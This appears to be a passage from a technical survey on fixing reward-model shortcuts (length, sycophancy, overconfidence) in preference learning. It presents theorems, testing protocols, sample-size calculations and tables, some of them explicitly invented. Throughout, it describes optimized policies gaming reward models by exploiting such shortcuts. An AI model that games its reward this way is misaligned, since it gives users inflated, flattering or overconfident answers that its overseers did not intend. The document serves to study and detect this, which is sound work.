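A correction is most promising when the reward model already judges content well and the shortcut is worth about the same, or nothing, on every prompt. RM-Bench's Normal split gives a rough check of how well a model judges content. The six models that SteerRM corrected scored about 74% on it, so they could still judge content to some extent once formatting counted for less. DeBERTa had almost no ability to do so on math problems.

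Retraining has a clearer advantage when the reward model needs to get better at recognizing quality. On its smaller model, DynaCF raised Hard accuracy about as much as SteerRM did on average, but without SteerRM's losses on the other two splits. This comparison is rough because the two methods used different reward models. Retraining is also better for sycophancy, because the reward model has to learn to tell when the user is right, which it can't learn from a fixed subtraction.

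A correction that works at first may stop working as the policy changes. A LOESS curve fitted to responses of up to 300 tokens is based on no data about the effect of length at 600 tokens, and a direction found in the reference policy's responses may represent the shortcut less well in the optimized policy's responses. Refitting the correction during training would take fairly little work, since the length curve and the length direction require fresh samples from the policy but no new preference labels.

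## Testing whether a shortcut is gone

A reward model can seem free of a shortcut on a fixed set of responses and still reward that shortcut in responses from the policy trained against it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from Park and colleagues (2024), who studied direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the trained policy itself implies a reward for each response. This implied reward correlated weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty shortened the responses, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implied reward on the policy's own responses.

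### What audit data can't show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on audit data alone can rule out this kind of failure in every case. Their theorem covers any number a developer could calculate from a fixed set of responses, including ranking accuracy, reward correlations and results on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. It applies even if the developer knows the original scores, the corrected scores, the amount of each shortcut and even the true reward of every response. They show that all the numbers calculated this way can be identical in four situations where the same fix has four different outcomes.

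The proof is a small example. Each response has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, measured in standard deviations. The true reward is accuracy, the reward model's score is the sum of all three features, and the fix subtracts length from that score. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so the fix appears to remove only the effect of length.

The four situations differ only in the reference policy, whose response lengths may correlate with confidence, accuracy, both or neither. Removing the length bonus changes the average of another feature by −1/β times its correlation with length, so the outcome depends on correlations that the audit data don't contain. The table uses β = 1.

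| Reference policy | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Removed |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Removed with a side effect |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Moved, with harm |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

Policy C's longer answers tend to be more confident and more accurate, so it loses some confidence and accuracy when length no longer raises its reward. A developer with only the audit data would see the same results for all four policies.

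This result shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each, using the other reward models in turn as the true reward. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Audit accuracy is therefore fairly informative when reward models differ a lot in quality, but less useful for judging a fix, because the models before and after it usually have similar accuracy.

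The theorem also requires the audit data to differ from the reference policy's responses. If the audit data are samples from that policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the optimized policy would do by weighting each sample by e^(r/β). This works for weak optimization, but under strong optimization nearly all the weight falls on a few rare responses and the estimate becomes unreliable.

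### What policy-induced data add

By a companion theorem, developers can always identify the outcome if they also have responses from two optimized policies, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score, and measure true reward and every off-target shortcut in both sets of responses. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these measurements. The theorem holds however the developer trained the two policies, so it also covers DPO.

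In practice, the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. It requires a complete list of shortcuts and a sound measure of true reward, and both are hard to get. If a developer tracks length, flattery and confidence, the test can show at most that the policy didn't move to flattery or confidence. A sound measure of true reward hardly exists for open-ended writing.

The definitions also use averages, so a fix could make a policy more flattering in medical conversations and less flattering about poems without changing the average. Developers who care about particular uses should therefore compare the policies separately on each.

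### What 30 published fixes measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify that its method had removed a shortcut.

- Five works show true reward falling in at least one setting. They are the papers by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang and Fein, each with colleagues. For Huang's length calibration and Fein's projection, the fall appeared in the best-of-64 re-test by Lamparth and colleagues.
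- Twelve works found that true reward rose in an optimized policy but didn't track off-target shortcuts from a stated list.
- Thirteen works didn't measure true reward in an optimized policy at all.

Some of the twelve methods probably did remove their target shortcut, even though the evidence is missing. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the twelve results are compatible even with a harmful switch to another shortcut. By their own definitions, a rise in true reward would rule out such a switch, so their argument works only if the reported win rates mismeasure true reward. This is quite possible when the judge is a language model biased toward long or confident answers.

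Showing that a fix works takes good results in many settings, since one bad result is enough to show that it can fail. Lamparth and colleagues used one reference policy in each experiment. That is enough to demonstrate failures, but they recommend using at least two to support a claim of success.

### Naming the shortcuts and running counterfactual pairs

Before anyone sees results, the developer should write down the target and off-target shortcuts, along with which direction of change would be harmful for each and how large a change would matter. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterward that a rise in flattery was small or that extra lists are harmless.

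Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and also suggest formatting, hedging and sensitivity to position. Any shortcut that correlates with the target in the reference policy's responses is also worth tracking, since removing the target's bonus will tend to change it. Automated searches can suggest further candidates.

The next step is to score counterfactual pairs for every shortcut on the list with both the original and corrected reward models. This takes little compute and catches obvious failures. If padding an answer changes the corrected score as much as it changed the original, the fix hasn't worked and there is no reason to train a policy. If padding used to add half a point and now lowers the score by half a point, the fix has probably overcorrected.

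A good result here is only a reason to continue testing, because the pairs are still audit data. Developers should repeat the comparison later with pairs made from the optimized policy's own responses. In experiments by Park and colleagues, such responses showed a correlation with length that was barely visible in the preference data.

### Optimizing from at least two reference policies

Best-of-N is the natural first test because it needs no training. The reference policy generates 64 responses to each prompt, and both reward models score all of them and select one each. With 1,000 prompts, the developer generates 64,000 responses but has to judge at most 2,000. When both models select the same response, the difference for that prompt is exactly zero, which makes the comparison more precise.

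How much optimization this represents follows from the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\log 64 - \frac{63}{64} \approx 4.16 - 0.98 \approx 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The true value can be lower, for example if the policy often repeats the same answer.

The same 64 responses can also approximate a KL-penalized policy. The developer draws one with probability proportional to e^(r/β) instead of always taking the top response. Lamparth and colleagues note that this approaches the exact KL-penalized solution as the number of samples grows. The developer can therefore preview how the fix behaves at a given β with little compute.

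Best-of-64 only selects among responses sampled from the reference policy, so the test also needs a short reinforcement learning run with each reward model.

The developer should repeat both procedures with a second reference policy of a different lineage, such as one built on another company's base model. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model may share the correlations that determine the results.

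Corrections fitted to data, such as a length curve, also need to be tested by refitting them on different data. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model's score curved upward with length, and they fitted a linear correction separately to two audit sets with different average lengths. The estimated bonus for length was 1.0 on one set and −1.4 on the other. With the same reward model and reference policy, subtracting one estimate lowered the policy's true reward and subtracting the other raised it. Fitting the correction on data from both human and AI labelers would reveal some of this sensitivity to the fitting data.

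### Comparing at equal KL and equal reward scale

A fix often changes the spread of the reward model's scores as well as which responses score higher. The change in spread doesn't affect best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. In reinforcement learning, however, a smaller spread acts like a larger KL penalty coefficient β and can make every shortcut look weaker.

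The four-policy example shows how much this can matter. With reference policy C, the optimized policy is 2.25 nats from the reference before the fix and 1 nat after it. Multiplying the corrected score by 1.5 brings the distance back to 2.25 nats. Confidence is then the same as before the fix, and true reward is 0.25 higher instead of 0.25 lower, which changes the outcome from "moved, with harm" to "removed". With policy D, the same adjustment changes the outcome from "overcorrected" to "moved, with harm", because the restored optimization goes into confidence.

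Developers should rescale the corrected score so that it has the same standard deviation as the original across responses to the same prompt. They should also save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal measured KL. The results should include a comparison at equal β too, because the outcome definitions hold β fixed. This second comparison shows what would happen if a team swapped the reward models and changed nothing else. If the corrected reward model does badly at equal β but well at equal KL, the team probably needs to adjust β.

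Comparisons at equal KL are fair only within one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found different curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning at the same distance from the initial policy, so a best-of-64 result shouldn't substitute for one from a reinforcement learning run that also reached 3.2 nats.

### Measuring true reward independently

The judge of true reward should not share training data, instructions or known biases with the reward model. For math and code, answer keys and unit tests are the obvious choice. For factual questions, a language model can check free-form answers against reference answers. Multiple-choice questions alone aren't enough, because with the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested, accuracy fell on trivia but not on multiple-choice questions.

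Open-ended answers require human judges or a language model from another source. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy to satisfy a written rubric and then asked judges who hadn't seen the rubric to rate its answers. The judges rated the trained policy higher than the starting model on completeness but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, but it illustrates how a judge using the same rubric might have missed the decline.

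Having judges compare answers of similar length is a simple check on length-controlled win rates.

### How many responses the test needs

Many shortcuts are rates, such as the share of answers that agree with a false claim. Suppose this rate is about 20% and the developer wants to detect a change of 3 percentage points. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of responses needed from each policy is:

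$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

The responses should answer different prompts, since ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten answers to ten prompts.

Tracking several shortcuts raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent shortcuts that haven't changed, there is a 23% chance that at least one appears to shift at the 5% significance level. Lamparth and colleagues don't adjust for this because they would rather report a false shift than miss a real one. A developer who divides the 5% among three shortcuts needs about 3,700 responses per policy.

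A small test can miss a real change. With 200 responses per policy, a rate near 20% has to change by almost 8 percentage points for the change to exceed the noise. Treating "no detectable shift" as "no shift" would therefore make a fix easier to certify with less data. To claim that flattery didn't rise, a developer should require the whole confidence interval for the change to lie below the largest rise they would accept.

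Sampling more responses also doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. In the GRPO experiment, the interval for trivia accuracy under the stronger length penalty was 23 points wide. Sampling error from 1,000 questions would by itself give an interval about 6 points wide, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between the four random seeds. If a rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point change takes about seven training runs per reward model.

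### Looking for unlisted shortcuts and optimizing harder

After measuring the listed shortcuts, the developer should compare the two policies' responses for differences that nobody predicted. A script can compare how often each policy uses every word, phrase and formatting mark. A language model can read samples from both and suggest how they differ. The developer should then confirm any differences on new prompts, because some of the thousands of words compared will differ by chance.

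Detecting rare behaviors requires large samples. Detecting that a word has risen from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses takes about 7,800 responses per policy, even if the developer knows which word to count. A test with a few hundred prompts could easily have missed the goblin references in OpenAI's models.

The KL divergence between the two optimized policies helps show whether a search for unlisted shortcuts is worthwhile. If it is near zero, the fix has hardly changed the policy. If it is large but both policies have the same true reward and use each listed shortcut equally, the fix has changed the policy in some way that the list doesn't cover.

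The last step is to repeat the measurements with more optimization. Going from best-of-64 to best-of-256, for example, raises the maximum KL from about 3.2 to 4.5 nats. For reinforcement learning, the developer can train for longer or lower β. A fix may raise true reward at 2 nats and lower it at 5, or it may only delay a collapse. Measuring a single checkpoint won't reveal either problem, but plotting true reward and each shortcut against KL will.

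### A worked verdict

The table shows invented results for a fix for the length shortcut. The reference policies are X and Y. Each result is the difference between the policy optimized with the corrected reward model and the one optimized with the original. All rows except length are in percentage points. Confidence is how often a policy gives a definite answer to an unanswerable question.

| Change caused by the fix | X, best-of-64 | X, training | Y, best-of-64 | Y, training |
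|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | −60 | −85 | −45 | −70 |
| Correct answers (true reward) | +3.1 | +4.6 | +0.8 | −5.2 |
| Agreement with false claims | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Definite answers to unanswerable questions | −0.9 | +2.1 | +3.4 | +7.3 |
| Answers with lists | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Verdict | Removed | Removed | Moved | Moved, with harm |

With 3,700 responses per policy, changes in the best-of-64 columns exceed the noise if they are larger than about 2.2 points. This applies to both the rate of correct answers, which is near 60%, and the rates of the three shortcuts, which are near 20%. For the training runs, we assume that variation between seeds raises the threshold to 4 points.

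Length fell in every column, so a team that tracked only length would have approved the fix. So would a team that tested only policy X. With policy Y, a problem was already visible in best-of-64, where confidence rose without a clear gain in correct answers, and training made this problem worse.

The good verdict for X after training is also less certain than it looks. Agreement with false claims rose by 1.5 points, but the margin of error is 4 points, so the true rise could be more than 5. If the team had set a limit of 3 points, it would need more training runs before it could say the fix meets it.

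### An error bound from audited edits

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi proves an upper limit on how often a model will be wrong after certain edits. The theorem applies to any classifier, including a reward model that picks the better of two responses, but Alavi tested it only in simulations.

The idea is that a valid edit changes a shortcut but not which response is better. The model's error rate on edited pairs therefore can't exceed its error rate on the original pairs plus the share of edits that change its choice. Some edits will damage the content by mistake, so a person checks a random sample of them. The bound is:

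$$\text{error} \le \hat e + \varepsilon_1 + \max_t \frac{\hat\Gamma_t + \varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta_t}$$

Here ê is the measured error rate on original pairs, and Γ̂_t is the share of accepted edits of type t that change the model's choice. The human check gives δ̄_t, an upper limit on the share of those edits that are bad. The ε terms allow for sampling error and shrink as the samples grow.

Suppose a reward model is wrong on 20% of 5,000 ordinary pairs. A developer tests it on three types of edit, with 5,000 accepted edits of each type, and at most 4% of the edits of any type change the model's choice. The developer also checks 300 edits of each type and finds no bad ones. At 95% confidence overall, up to 1.7% of the edits of each type could still be bad, ε₁ is 0.020 and ε₂ is 0.023. The bound is then 0.20 + 0.020 + (0.04 + 0.023)/(1 − 0.017), or about 28%. With only 500 pairs and 500 edits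 of each type, it would be about 38%.

The bound holds for any mixture of the original pairs and the three kinds of edited pair. In Alavi's simulations, it held in all 200 repetitions. It requires that the chance of obtaining a valid edit doesn't depend on the pair's content. If an automatic checker rejects more edits of difficult answers, the certified data will be easier than they should be. The bound also requires pairs and edits that weren't used to build the fix.

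The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts outside the three types of edit, or responses that combine several edits. It also gives no guarantee for groups where a shortcut always favors the worse response, because it bounds an average over edited pairs. Most importantly, the edited pairs are audit data, so the certificate can strengthen the check with counterfactual pairs but doesn't cover responses that a policy will write after optimization.

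### Tail calibration for best-of-N

Best-of-N depends mainly on the responses with the highest scores. With N = 64, the selected response comes from the top 1% of the policy's score distribution 47% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose checking directly whether these responses are any good. If Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at score quantile u, best-of-N achieves an average true reward of:

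$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Suppose that 38% of responses in the bottom 90% of scores are correct, 65% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and only 30% of those in the top 1%. Formulaic answers that exploit a shortcut could cause such a drop at the top. The formula gives:

| N | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 16 | 55% |
| 32 | 54% |
| 64 | 48% |
| 256 | 33% |

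Accuracy improves at first because selection favors the good responses below the top 1%. With a larger N, more of the selected responses come from the bad top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that true reward can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere.

Their theory also identifies which errors cause this. Independent Gaussian noise doesn't, but noise that often takes extreme values eventually returns true reward to the level of a random response. True reward can fall below that level when errors are largest on bad responses, even if the noise is Gaussian. A shortcut could cause this if poor answers vary more than good ones in how much they flatter the user.

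Their warning signal, tail excess, is the average true reward of responses with the top few percent of scores, minus the average for all responses. A negative value means high-scoring responses are worse on average than random ones. They calculate tail excess on half of the prompts. If it is negative, they use the same half to choose a maximum N, then test that limit on the other half.

The experiment covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The tail excess for the top four responses was negative in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a programming task. One reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. In the six combinations with negative tail excess, limiting N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer selection rule that needed no warning signal gained about as much.

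Tail excess predicted where a limit on N would help with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that tail excess is a better predictor. The advantage of tail excess is that it connects the problem to particular values of N.

The signal requires true-reward labels for the responses, and it can't validate selection at any N larger than the number of responses in the pool. In the invented example, the top 12.5% of responses are about 16 points better than average, so a pool of 32 would not reveal that the top 1% is bad. A defect in the top 0.1% affects at most 3.2% of selections at N = 32, but 63% at N = 1,000.

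You also can't tell from tail excess which shortcut is responsible. In one experiment by Gui and colleagues, a reward model that scored math answers without seeing the questions did worse at large N. The clear drop disappeared when they kept the usual chat format and masked the question, so the format may have mattered more than the missing information.

A developer can replace true reward in the formula with a measure of a shortcut, such as length or agreement with false claims, to estimate how much of that shortcut best-of-N would select at every N up to the pool size. Comparing these curves for the original and corrected scores gives the off-target shifts, and the same pool can be used for both, so no more sampling is needed.

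### When to reject a fix

A team should reject a fix if optimizing the corrected score gives lower true reward than optimizing the original, by more than the noise, at equal KL and at the amount of optimization the team plans to use. This holds however much the fix improves results on audit data, such as the correlation with length, the RM-Bench score or an error bound. A weaker version of the same correction may still work, but it needs its own test.

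The team should also reject a fix if a harmful off-target shortcut rises and true reward doesn't. This happened with policy Y under best-of-64 in the invented example. The policy's answers were shorter, but users would have received more confident answers to unanswerable questions and no clear gain in accuracy.

If true reward and the use of a harmful shortcut both rise after a fix, whether to accept the fix depends on the limit set before the test. A small increase in lists may be acceptable if answers become more accurate. But a rise in agreement with false claims can be a reason to reject the fix even when average accuracy improves, because the harm may fall on a few users in serious situations.

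A failure matters less if it occurs only at an optimization strength the team won't use. For example, if true reward falls only above N = 100 and the product uses best-of-16, the team can keep the fix and enforce a limit on N. If the fix fails with only one reference policy, the team can still use it with the other. In the invented example, the fix might be acceptable for policy X once more training runs have narrowed the uncertainty about agreement with false claims. The team would have to repeat the test when it moves to a new base model, because the correlations among length, confidence and accuracy may differ.
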